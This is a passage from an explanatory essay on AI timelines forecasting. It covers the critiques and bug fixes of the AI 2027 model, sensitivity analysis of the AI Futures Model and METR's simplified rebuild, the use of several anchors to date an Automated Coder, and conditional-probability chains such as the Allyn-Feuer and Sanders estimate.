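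| Gap still to cross (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Running several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialising in the company's own work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
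| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The program calculates the first gap much as the simpler method does, and draws the others from the forecasters' distributions. It correlates the draws, because if one gap is hard to close, the others probably are too. It then applies the same speed-up from AI research.

This gave medians of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch had the smallest estimate for longer tasks, so its later date comes from the other gaps, where there is much less data. The post *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this kind of forecast has a poor record, because people tend to discover new gaps after AI crosses the ones they listed. The "anything else" row allows for that, but its size is a guess.

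### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned the rule about shrinking doublings into an equation. Let T₀ be the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. Then n doublings take

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T₀/α. With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 10%, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving for n gives the time horizon H at time t, starting from H₀:

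H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With the model's numbers, the time horizon is 15 minutes divided by (1 − t/45)^6.58, where t is in months. It reaches about 38 hours after two years, five working years after three, and nine million working years after 44 months. At 45 months, in January 2029, the formula divides by zero. When titotal used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

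A formula can fail at some distant point and still be a good approximation before then. The more serious problem is that the limit T₀/α contains neither the starting time horizon nor the one an SC needs. Lifland's median requirement is about 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months to the exponential case, but less than eight to the superexponential one. The starting point matters even less:

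| Starting time horizon | Doublings to reach 10 years | Months if exponential | Months if superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |
| 15 milliseconds | 32.2 | 145 | 43 |
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 4 hours | 12.3 | 55 | 33 |

Peter Johnson, the other main critic, had already found this by experiment. He ran only the superexponential cases, with starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours, and the forecast hardly changed. By the formula, this nearly millionfold range moves the date by only 11 months, and the speed-up from AI research roughly halves that.

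Lifland at first defended the model. In a test of the full simulation, lowering the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds had moved the median from 2027 to 2035, so the starting horizon did affect the forecast. But the most likely year barely moved, because the superexponential runs still finished early. The median shifted because the exponential runs finished years later. Zvi points out in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that with this start the model still gave SC a 5.8% chance of arriving in 2025, which is implausible for an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks. Lifland later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low.

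He explained that the 45% chance of superexponential growth was meant for an AI with a 15-minute time horizon, and that anyone who starts from a shorter horizon should lower that chance too. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* added that the first doubling time should also rise, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI is. If the doubling time is 5 months at a 15-minute time horizon, an AI with a 1-millisecond horizon should be further back on the same curve, where a doubling takes about 40 months. It would need 29 years to reach 15 minutes, instead of the less than four years it would need if its first doubling took 5 months.

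This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't change the published forecast, which starts at 15 minutes. With the median doubling time, the superexponential runs in that forecast still reach an infinite time horizon in 45 months, whatever horizon an SC requires. These runs made up 45% of Lifland's simulation, and most of them finished early, so they largely determined the chance of SC by 2027. Lifland replied, in a comment that Zvi quotes, that without them this chance would be significantly lower but still above 10%.

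The original program also held α at 10% in every superexponential run. With Lifland's other inputs at their medians, an α of 5% would raise the result from 37 months to 51, and 15% would lower it to 28. A reader who varied only the inputs that had distributions would have missed this sensitivity.

### A missing minus one

The model's main bug was in how it calculated AI's speed-up of research. To find it, titotal ran the model backwards, since equations that describe this speed-up should also give sensible values for the past. The model implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The backward run also gave speeds below 1x, which would mean that AI had once slowed research down.

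The program raised the speed of algorithmic progress from 1.1x to 8.5x by multiplying it by a constant factor for each month of progress. Lifland had meant to do this to the part that AI contributes, which is the speed minus one. That part grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The two versions start and end at the same values but differ in between:

| Share of the way to SC | Speed in the published code | Intended speed |
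|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| Halfway | 3.06x | 1.87x |
| SC | 8.5x | 8.5x |

The same question of whether to subtract one applied to coding uplift. In this case the published version was clearly wrong, because it allowed AI's contribution to be negative.

Fixing this bug alone moves the simpler method's median nine months later. It also brings the backward run closer to people's estimates of past speed-ups, and it makes the superexponential curve fit METR's older data much better. AI Futures Project attributes much of that improvement to luck. The group hadn't run the model backwards before publishing, and thinks it would have found the bug if it had.

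### Curves that did not come from the model

Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up describes how they extrapolated RE-Bench scores by fitting an S-shaped curve to past record scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2.0. The curve predicted that AI would reach a score of 1.5 in 2026. But titotal found no code in the program that used this curve. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand. Jurkovic's most likely date was in 2025, before the curve's whole 80% interval.

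At first, titotal also wrote that the write-up omitted these ranges, but retracted the claim because they were in a table. Lifland said the curve had informed the ranges, which is a legitimate way to use an extrapolation. Still, readers could easily have thought the forecast depended on the data more than it did.

The ceiling was another weak point. The April text, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, states that changing it makes little difference, which is true between 1.75 and 2.25, the range the forecasters tried. But if the ceiling were 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5, and when titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. AI Futures Project rejects such a low ceiling because people had already scored higher, but agrees that the RE-Bench step had little purpose. The group left that step out of the AI Futures Model,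 which replaced this model in December 2025.

More people saw the other misleading curve, a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed METR's measurements and a line climbing to an SC in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the scenario's text, later shared versions with results for new AI models, which they presented as early support for the forecast. titotal found that the graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest AI models, which fitted the line badly. Its caption also described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The model hadn't produced the line. Lifland compared the line with the simulation runs that reach SC in March 2027 and agreed that it didn't represent them.

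AI Futures Project later found another bug in the graph. The code had made each doubling of the logarithm of time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of time horizon itself. As a result, the graph's line was higher during 2025 than almost any run of the model. The group apologised, but argued that the mistake had made its case look weaker, because new AI models would have been further above the model's typical run than above the line.

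That is right about the direction of the new results, but it doesn't answer titotal's complaint that people judged the model by how well a line fitted the data, when that line didn't come from the model.

### Why the authors still expect superexponential growth

Lifland and Jurkovic originally gave several reasons to expect superexponential growth even without AI speeding up research. titotal showed that one of them, that companies now release models sooner after training them, supported the opposite conclusion. If companies took longer to release older models, then AI reached those models' level earlier than the release dates suggest, and progress since then has been slower than those dates imply. Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew the argument.

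The second reason for assuming superexponential growth was METR's data, in which time horizon had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months over the whole period from 2019. Johnson objected that the model already included AI speeding up research, which could explain this acceleration by itself, so also using the acceleration to justify superexponential growth would count the same evidence twice. Zvi thinks the model doesn't double count, because AI helping researchers is a different mechanism from time horizons becoming easier to extend as they get longer. Johnson's objection still applies to the data, because a single acceleration can't show that both mechanisms are at work.

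The data also can't show which superexponential curve to use. titotal fitted two with three parameters each, and they matched METR's 11 points almost equally well. One had the time horizon reaching infinity before 2030, while the other put it at a few months in 2030. titotal then compared six curves, each supported by a plausible argument about which data to trust. One never reached SC, and the others reached it on dates from mid-2026 to 2035. AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed with it.

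The group therefore relies on two conceptual arguments, and now thinks that 45% was too low. The first starts from METR's definition of time horizon, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. An AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, then time horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point before that amount is reached, because an exponential never reaches infinity.

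I find no flaw in that as far as it goes, but it says little about the next few years.

The point at which an AI's time horizon becomes infinite could be decades away, and growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before it. The horizon might instead stay finite, though very large, if the AI succeeds slightly less often as tasks get longer. AI Futures Project considers that less likely but possible.

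The second argument is that longer tasks depend on different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes. The latter skills apply repeatedly within a long task and carry over between tasks, so progress in them should lengthen time horizons quickly. titotal doubts this for language models, which learn from examples, because there are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

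To see what this argument implied for the curve, Lifland estimated how hard various doublings were before calculating the α those estimates implied. Comparing hours-long tasks with weeks-long ones gave an α of about 7%, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. With the other inputs at Lifland's medians, a constant α of 7% means 45 months of progress before the time horizon is long enough, and 30% means 15 months. The model's 10% is within this range, but the range is too wide to support a particular year.

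### From August 2027 to November 2029

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, before titotal's audit came out, with changes that Johnson suggested or inspired. Lifland and Jurkovic list how much each one moved the median:

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer time horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
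| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | No change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of growth in computation | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about α | 1 month later | 1 month later |

The effects don't add up exactly, because they interact and each is estimated from a limited number of random runs. Together they moved Lifland's median for the simpler method from August 2027 to February 2029, and for benchmarks-and-gaps from December 2028 to March 2030. Fixing the missing minus one then moved the simpler method's median to November 2029. The probability it gave to SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

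The largest change was to a structural assumption, rather than a bug fix or a change to an input. The original model did not properly account for diminishing returns, the tendency for each further improvement to take more research than the last.

In titotal's view, the May version still had most of the original's problems and was more complicated, with even less data per parameter. The AI Futures Project considers a shift of this size normal in a young field and stresses that a 30% chance by the end of 2027 is still substantial. Zvi agrees that the criticisms change the dates more than the overall picture. Someone deciding what to do about AI in 2027 might act similarly at 30% and 55%, but correcting the method still moved its median more than two years later.

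### Whether to publish a flawed model

titotal objected most strongly to people making life decisions based on the model. In physics, titotal argues, a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a good match with data before anyone relies on it, and this one had neither. People should instead look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty about AI.

AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid making assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive. Law school, for example, has a large upfront cost and benefits spread over a whole career, so deciding whether to go without considering AI means assuming that it is far away, while avoiding such long commitments means assuming that it could be close. Since intuition will play a part anyway, the group would rather combine it with a model than use it alone. Publishing the model also shows where the dates come from, lets others improve the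 model, and produces predictions that people can check before a superhuman coder arrives.

The audit is good evidence for publishing the model, since nobody could have found an error like the missing minus one in an unexplained hunch. AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for their corrections. But readers also need to know how much of a model is judgment. The group added a prominent disclaimer about this only in December 2025, eight months after publication, when the scenario had reached a very large audience.

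### Mistakes that running the program cannot find

In the same month, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed an error in one of the model's inputs, which no test of the code would have caught because the program handled the input as intended. Lifland had estimated that it would take 6.9 months to make an SC fast and cheap enough. He had based this estimate on cost and speed instead of speed and the number of copies a company could run. The corrected calculation gives about 0.7 years using RE-Bench data and 1.9 years using Epoch AI's price data.

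The corrected median of November 2029 depends on many other numbers of this kind. An auditor can confirm that the program uses an α of 10% as described and measure how far the date moves at 7% or 30%. To find out which value is right, the auditor would need evidence about how AI progresses on tasks lasting months or years, but METR's longest tasks at the time took people about 30 hours.

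## Varying the inputs and replacing parts of the model

Most timelines models contain more inputs set by judgment than anyone could research properly, so it helps to know which ones most affect the result. Changing one input at a time gives a rough idea, but the answer depends on how far each input is moved, and this method misses effects that appear only when two inputs change together. Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once, over their whole distributions, and estimates how much each contributes to the spread in the result.

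Testing a model's equations requires replacing part of the model and seeing whether the forecast date changes, because varying the inputs leaves the equations the same. METR and the AI Futures Project both did this with the AI Futures Model in 2026.

### Dividing the spread among the inputs

Call the model's result Y and one of its inputs X. Hold X at some value, let everything else vary, and take the average result, E[Y|X]. Then repeat this for other values of X. If the average moves a lot, X matters. The first-order index compares that movement with the total variance of the result:

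first-order index = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

*Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, the documentation for the gsa-module software package, describes the index for an input X as the reduction in variance from fixing X. An index of 0.8 means that learning the true value of X would remove 80% of the variance, on average.

Some inputs have much of their effect in combination with others. Homma and Saltelli proposed a total index to count that part too:

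total index = 1 − Var(E[Y|all inputs except X]) / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if everything except X were known. If it is close to zero, a forecaster can fix X at any reasonable value.

The three-input model is simple enough to do by hand. Its wait T is the doubling time d multiplied by the number of doublings N, so the logarithms add:

ln T = ln d + ln N

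Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 for ln d and 0.2 for ln N. Around Kokotajlo's medians, this gives 80% intervals of 3.0 to 8.3 months for the doubling time and 3.3 to 5.5 for the number of doublings. If the two are independent, their log variances add to 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, so the doubling time accounts for 80% of the variance and the number of doublings for 20%. The total indices are also 80% and 20%, because in a sum neither input changes the effect of the other.

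When the forecast is measured in months rather than logarithms, the inputs multiply, so an extra doubling adds more time when doublings are slow. If both inputs have lognormal distributions, the first-order indices are 78% and 18%, and the remaining 3% or so comes from the interaction between the inputs. Both total indices include this interaction, which brings them to 82% and 22%.

Interactions can be much larger. In the time-horizon method of the AI 2027 model, the horizon that a Superhuman Coder needs matters a great deal on an exponential curve and much less on a superexponential one. These are the waits in months, before any speed-up from AI research:

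| Growth | 1.5 months needed | 10 years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 | 73 |
| Superexponential | 29 | 37 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the shape of the curve has a first-order index of 61% and the requirement has one of 29%. The other 10% comes from their interaction, so the total indices are 71% and 39%. Someone who tested the requirement only on the superexponential curve would have found a difference of eight months and might have stopped investigating it.

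This example treats a structural assumption, the shape of the curve, as an input with two possible values. The method is useful, but it covers only the alternatives that someone thought to list.

For a large model, a computer estimates the indices from many runs. *sensobol*, by Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, describes a package for the programming language R that does this, including for interactions among up to four inputs.

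### What the shares depend on

The 80% share in the example depends on the standard deviation assumed for ln d. If that were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the same equation would give equal shares.

This matters because forecasters usually choose the distributions by judgment. If AC needs an uplift of 20x, a standard deviation of 0.2 for the number of doublings puts present uplift between about 1.4x and 2.9x with 80% probability. The lower result of METR's experiment, 1.04x, would need 8.9 doublings, which is 3.7 standard deviations from the median. Anyone who takes that result seriously needs a wider distribution, which will make the number of doublings look more important.

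Overconfidence about an input therefore makes that input look unimportant. Cotra gave algorithmic progress a single growth rate for each anchor, so its sensitivity index would have been zero, even though her error about it turned out to shift her forecast date more than her error about any other trend.

Both indices also assume independent inputs, but in the three-input model the doubling time and the number of doublings both rely on Anthropic's staff surveys. If their logarithms had a correlation of 0.5, the 80% interval for the wait would widen from 12–38 months to about 11–42 months. The first-order indices would become 89% and 57%. They add up to more than 100% because a forecaster who learned one input would also learn something about the other.

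In some runs of a timelines model, the milestone arrives after a century or never. The variance in arrival year then mostly reflects those runs, or is not finite, and the highest-ranked inputs may be the ones that separate 2060 from 2090. A reader who cares about the next five years would do better to analyse a different output, such as whether AC arrives by 2030, which may well change the ranking.

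### The AI Futures Model in three stages

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has 33 parameters by METR's count. Most of them feed into a loop in which AI research improves AI, and the improved AI speeds up the research.

The model measures AI's ability by effective compute, the product of training compute C and software efficiency S. Forecasters enter the future growth of compute and of human research staff as fixed schedules. Software efficiency comes from research:

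dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research taste × experiment throughput

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results, and throughput is how much experimenting gets done. The exponent β sets how quickly returns diminish. Each time S doubles, researchers need 2^β times as much effort to keep S growing at the same percentage rate. That is 23% more effort if β is 0.3, and twice as much if β is 1.

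Throughput depends on both coding labour and compute for experiments, and neither fully makes up for a shortage of the other. A company with unlimited coders would still have to wait for its experiments to run. Adding coders in parallel also has diminishing returns. By default, four times as much coding labour counts as only twice as much.

In the stage that ends with an Automated Coder, the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The curve levels off at 105% by default, so AI can do every task at some finite level of effective compute. Kwa, who wrote METR's summary of the model, calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

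The position of this curve depends on how much effective compute AC requires. The December version estimated this by converting METR's time horizon trend from a trend over time into a trend over effective compute, extending it until the horizon was long enough for AC, and using the effective compute at that point. The default median for the required horizon was about 125 years of human work.

The main change from AC to a Superhuman AI Researcher is in research taste. By default, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as a median one. AI's taste improves through this human range as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses. Average taste therefore rises slowly at first, while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, and then much faster.

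After SAR, AI does all of the research. Progress then keeps accelerating only if research taste improves fast enough to more than offset diminishing returns, so the rate of that improvement largely determines the speed of takeoff.

An input to one stage can also affect a later one. When a user of the model's website changed how sharply the time-horizon trend bends, the time from AC to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four, although the bend does not directly affect progress after AC. The developers attribute this to AC arriving later, when compute is growing more slowly.

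With Kokotajlo's inputs, the December model gave a median of 2029 for AC. Replacing his superexponential curve with an exponential one moved the median to 2034. Then using the faster doubling time since 2024, about four months, brought it back to 2030. People can reasonably disagree about both choices, and each shifts the median by four or five years.

The AI Futures Project also worked out why its new model gave later dates than the AI 2027 one. With inputs at their medians and superexponential growth, SC had moved by about five years, to December 2031:

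| What changed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before SC | 2 years |
| Compute for experiments limits progress | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizon | 1 year |

The top two rows account for three of the five years. They are mainly changes to the equations, which no sensitivity analysis of the old model's inputs would have found.

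### METR's rebuild with eight inputs

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR spent about 15 hours building a much smaller model on the same general plan. It leaves out time horizon and research taste, treats AI research as a single pool of tasks, and has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × ln(C × S / E½)))

L is human research labour and f is the share of tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes AI does these tasks in negligible time. People then concentrate on the rest, so automating half of the tasks doubles the effective workforce, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute.

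| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Diminishing returns to software research, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of those returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human labour | Doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
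| Compute | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then more slowly |

The share of automated tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it, so Kwa forecast the date of 99% automation. With the inputs of February 2026, the median was late 2032. That forecast is now out of date. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a SAR, a similar milestone, during 2027.

A short calculation shows where the date comes from. At the midpoints of the ranges, 37.5% of tasks are automated and 1/v is 2.85. The natural logarithm of the odds, f/(1 − f), has to rise from −0.5 to 4.6. Each unit of that rise requires the natural logarithm of effective compute to rise by 2.85, so it has to rise by about 14.6 in total, which is a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Software efficiency grows 5x a year and compute grows 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x a year. At that rate the increase takes 5.7 years, until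 September 2031. The simulation gives a date about a year later because compute growth slows after 2029 and software becomes harder to improve.

In the same calculation, the date depends much more on the speed of automation than on the present share of automation. Raising 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 moves the date from the end of 2028 to spring 2034, while varying the present share across its whole range, from 25% to 50%, moves it by only about 15 months.

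Kwa's own sensitivity analysis plots the median date against each input while the other inputs vary. This is close to the first-order index but uses a median instead of an average. High β and slow automation delay the date most, and the other inputs have modest effects. Setting β to 0.9 gives a median of about 2034, and 1/v has to be above 3.6 to push the median to 2036. Labour's share of the returns matters little because labour and compute both grow quickly in the model.

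This ranking depends partly on the range Kwa chose for each input. His range for the present automation share, 25% to 50%, corresponds to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. Two weeks later, METR published its experiment with open-source developers, and its estimates of 1.04x and 1.2x both fall below that range. Starting the short calculation at 1.04x would delay 99% automation by three years. Those estimates are probably too low for an AI company, but present automation looks like a minor input partly because Kwa's range excludes low values.

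Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought the small model gave an implausibly high probability even to 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that the model's forecast was more certain than Kwa's own. One likely cause is that the model draws its inputs independently. A date after 2036 requires both strong diminishing returns and slow automation, which independent draws seldom produce together. Both could easily be true if AI research is harder to automate than people think.

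The rebuild shows that the larger model's time horizon and separate treatment of research taste aren't necessary to get a date in the early 2030s. This is useful because Kwa's main complaint was how strongly time horizon affected the result. It is weaker evidence that the date is right, because Kwa took the inputs from other timelines models and from asking around. The compute schedule after 2030 also imitates the one in the AI Futures Model, so the two models could easily share the same mistakes.

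### Why time horizon became a weak anchor

The AI Futures Project was also looking for a replacement for time horizon, because nobody knew what horizon AC requires and people disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend.

Guesses about the required horizon vary widely. In December, Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, these horizons are just over ten doublings apart, which would take about three and a half years at four months per doubling, or six years at seven.

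More data of the same kind wouldn't settle this. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do the project alone. Neither reading is more correct than the other, because none of METR's tasks involve going back and forth with a person.

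Benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work, which makes the threshold even harder to set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can only handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. If this is right, the benchmark horizon that corresponds to AC must be longer than it would be if the benchmark tasks were realistic.

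METR's measurements were also becoming less reliable, because its tasks were nearly too easy for the latest models. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reported that even the enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In a reply to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a METR researcher conceded that Opus 4.6's horizon was too long for those tasks to measure accurately. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

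An error in today's horizon changes the forecast date little by itself. If the true value is half the estimate, AI needs one more doubling, which takes perhaps four months. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, which would delay the forecast date by less than a month.

Whether doublings are getting faster affects the forecast more than almost anything else, but the evidence for it has to come from the longest tasks. METR has few of those, and most have only estimated human times. If the estimates are systematically too high or too low, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be wrong.

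### Three anchors for the same milestone

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the threshold for AC and kept the rest of the model the same for all three.

With the time-horizon anchor, the forecaster still chooses the horizon that AC needs. With the uplift anchor, the forecaster enters today's coding uplift and how fast uplift minus one is doubling. The model uses these two numbers and an assumption about how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed to calculate the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a threshold.

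The revenue anchor uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. They extend that relationship and guess how much revenue the company would have when it first gets an AC. ECI was rising 15 points a year, which would mean revenue growing tenfold every year. They expect a slowdown, and use 5x to 7x a year as their median for current growth. At those rates, a revenue guess ten times too high would push the forecast date for AC back by 14 to 17 months.

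Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely tied to coding ability. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues use their judgment to adjust the growth rate for these factors. They give uplift the most weight because its value at AC is less uncertain and its growth looks closer to exponential.

All three anchors gave similar dates, which surprised the group and made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He moved the model's combined result one month earlier to get his median of November 2027.

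If forecasts based on uplift and revenue had both given 2035, the earlier dates would have looked like the product of one doubtful guess about time horizon. They did not both give 2035, so that explanation is now less likely.

But the same three people chose the inputs for every anchor, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had already published forecasts for AC. In a footnote, Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs. Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs before calculating the dates.

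That helps, but I doubt it removes the problem. Someone who expects AC in 2028 will probably find a revenue threshold more plausible if a company could reach it by about 2028, even without doing the arithmetic. Nobody has observed an AI company with an AC, so this expectation can easily influence the choice of threshold.

The anchors also share every part of the model except the threshold, so if compute grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates are too early. Some of the evidence overlaps too, since the uplift trend comes from Anthropic's staff surveys and the revenue growth rate is based partly on Anthropic's revenue.

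Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a second and third estimate. Suppose that each anchor alone has a standard error of 12 months. Averaging three independent estimates would reduce this to about 7 months, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would fall only to about 11 months. Nobody knows the real correlation, but given how much the anchors share, Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence seems about right. A stronger test would have different people set the inputs for each anchor, without knowing what the others had chosen.

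### One model, three forecasters

Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland each enter their own inputs. Their published forecasts for AC look like this when measured in months from mid-August 2026:

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% | 90% if symmetric on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 5 | 15 | 44 | 45 |
| Halstead | 5 | 29 | 281 | 168 |
| Lifland | 10 | 41 | 530 | 168 |

The last column shows what a lognormal distribution would give, as in the worked example, where the wait is a product of uncertain quantities. In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the 90th percentile wait to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile. Kokotajlo's forecast fits this almost exactly, with both ratios about three. For Halstead and Lifland, this rule gives August 2040, but their published dates are 2050 and 2070 respectively. They both put extra probability on AC taking decades.

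Only part of this extra probability comes from the inputs. When Halstead cut the August model's chance of AC by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, the 90th percentile moved from around 2035 to 2050. Of the 20 years between Halstead's 90th percentile and Kokotajlo's, the inputs account for about five and this adjustment for about fifteen.

Lifland's inputs produced a long tail before he adjusted the results by hand. In December 2025, they gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062, which he moved to mid-2032 and 2085.

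The first-order index can also measure this disagreement if we treat the choice of forecaster as an input. If the forecasters are weighted equally, a rough calculation from their percentiles on a log scale gives an index of about 14%. The rest of the variance is uncertainty within each forecast, so picking the right forecaster would narrow the range much less than the gap between their medians suggests.

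New evidence has brought some of their inputs closer together. One is how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, which mostly affects the time after AC. Unpublished results from the research group P-Zero led Lifland to raise his median for this input from 2.1 to 2.3 and influenced Halstead's choice of 2.69. Kokotajlo kept his at 3 because it was already higher than theirs.

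The dates have not converged in the same way. A reader of the August post remarked that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for TED-AI had not drawn closer, even though Kokotajlo's median was now less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning, because a gap of the same length matters more in practice as the dates approach. The reader also asked which milestones would settle the difference, but Lifland named none in his reply.

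## Splitting a forecast into conditional questions for experts

To find milestones that would settle a disagreement like the one between Kokotajlo and Lifland, forecasters break a forecast into smaller questions. The simplest way is to list the events that must all happen before some date, estimate how likely each one is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

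The formula is always correct, but the result can still be badly wrong if the list includes events that aren't necessary or if people estimate the probabilities poorly.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a forecast of this kind, entered in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast "transformative AGI", which must also be in use at scale by 2043. This is a much higher bar than an Automated Coder because the AI must do physical work as well.

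| Step | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| An hour of human-equivalent work costs under $25 to run | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
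| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning of danger | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The lowest figure, for running costs, is easy to check. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, and think it 80% likely that an AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They consider current hardware 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expect it to improve about a hundredfold. An AGI would therefore have to run on no more than a thousandth of the brain's computation. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that this would be enough is about 17%, close to their 16%.

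Cotra's median estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a few hundred thousand times lower. With that number, the same calculation gives this step a probability of nearly 80%, and the final answer rises from 0.4% to about 2%. An AGI that needs less computation also needs fewer chips, so the step about chips and power should become more likely too. Raising that step's probability to 90% brings the final answer to about 4%, still well below the judges' range.

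### Why long chains give small numbers

With ten steps, even fairly optimistic estimates multiply to a low probability:

| Probability of each step | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
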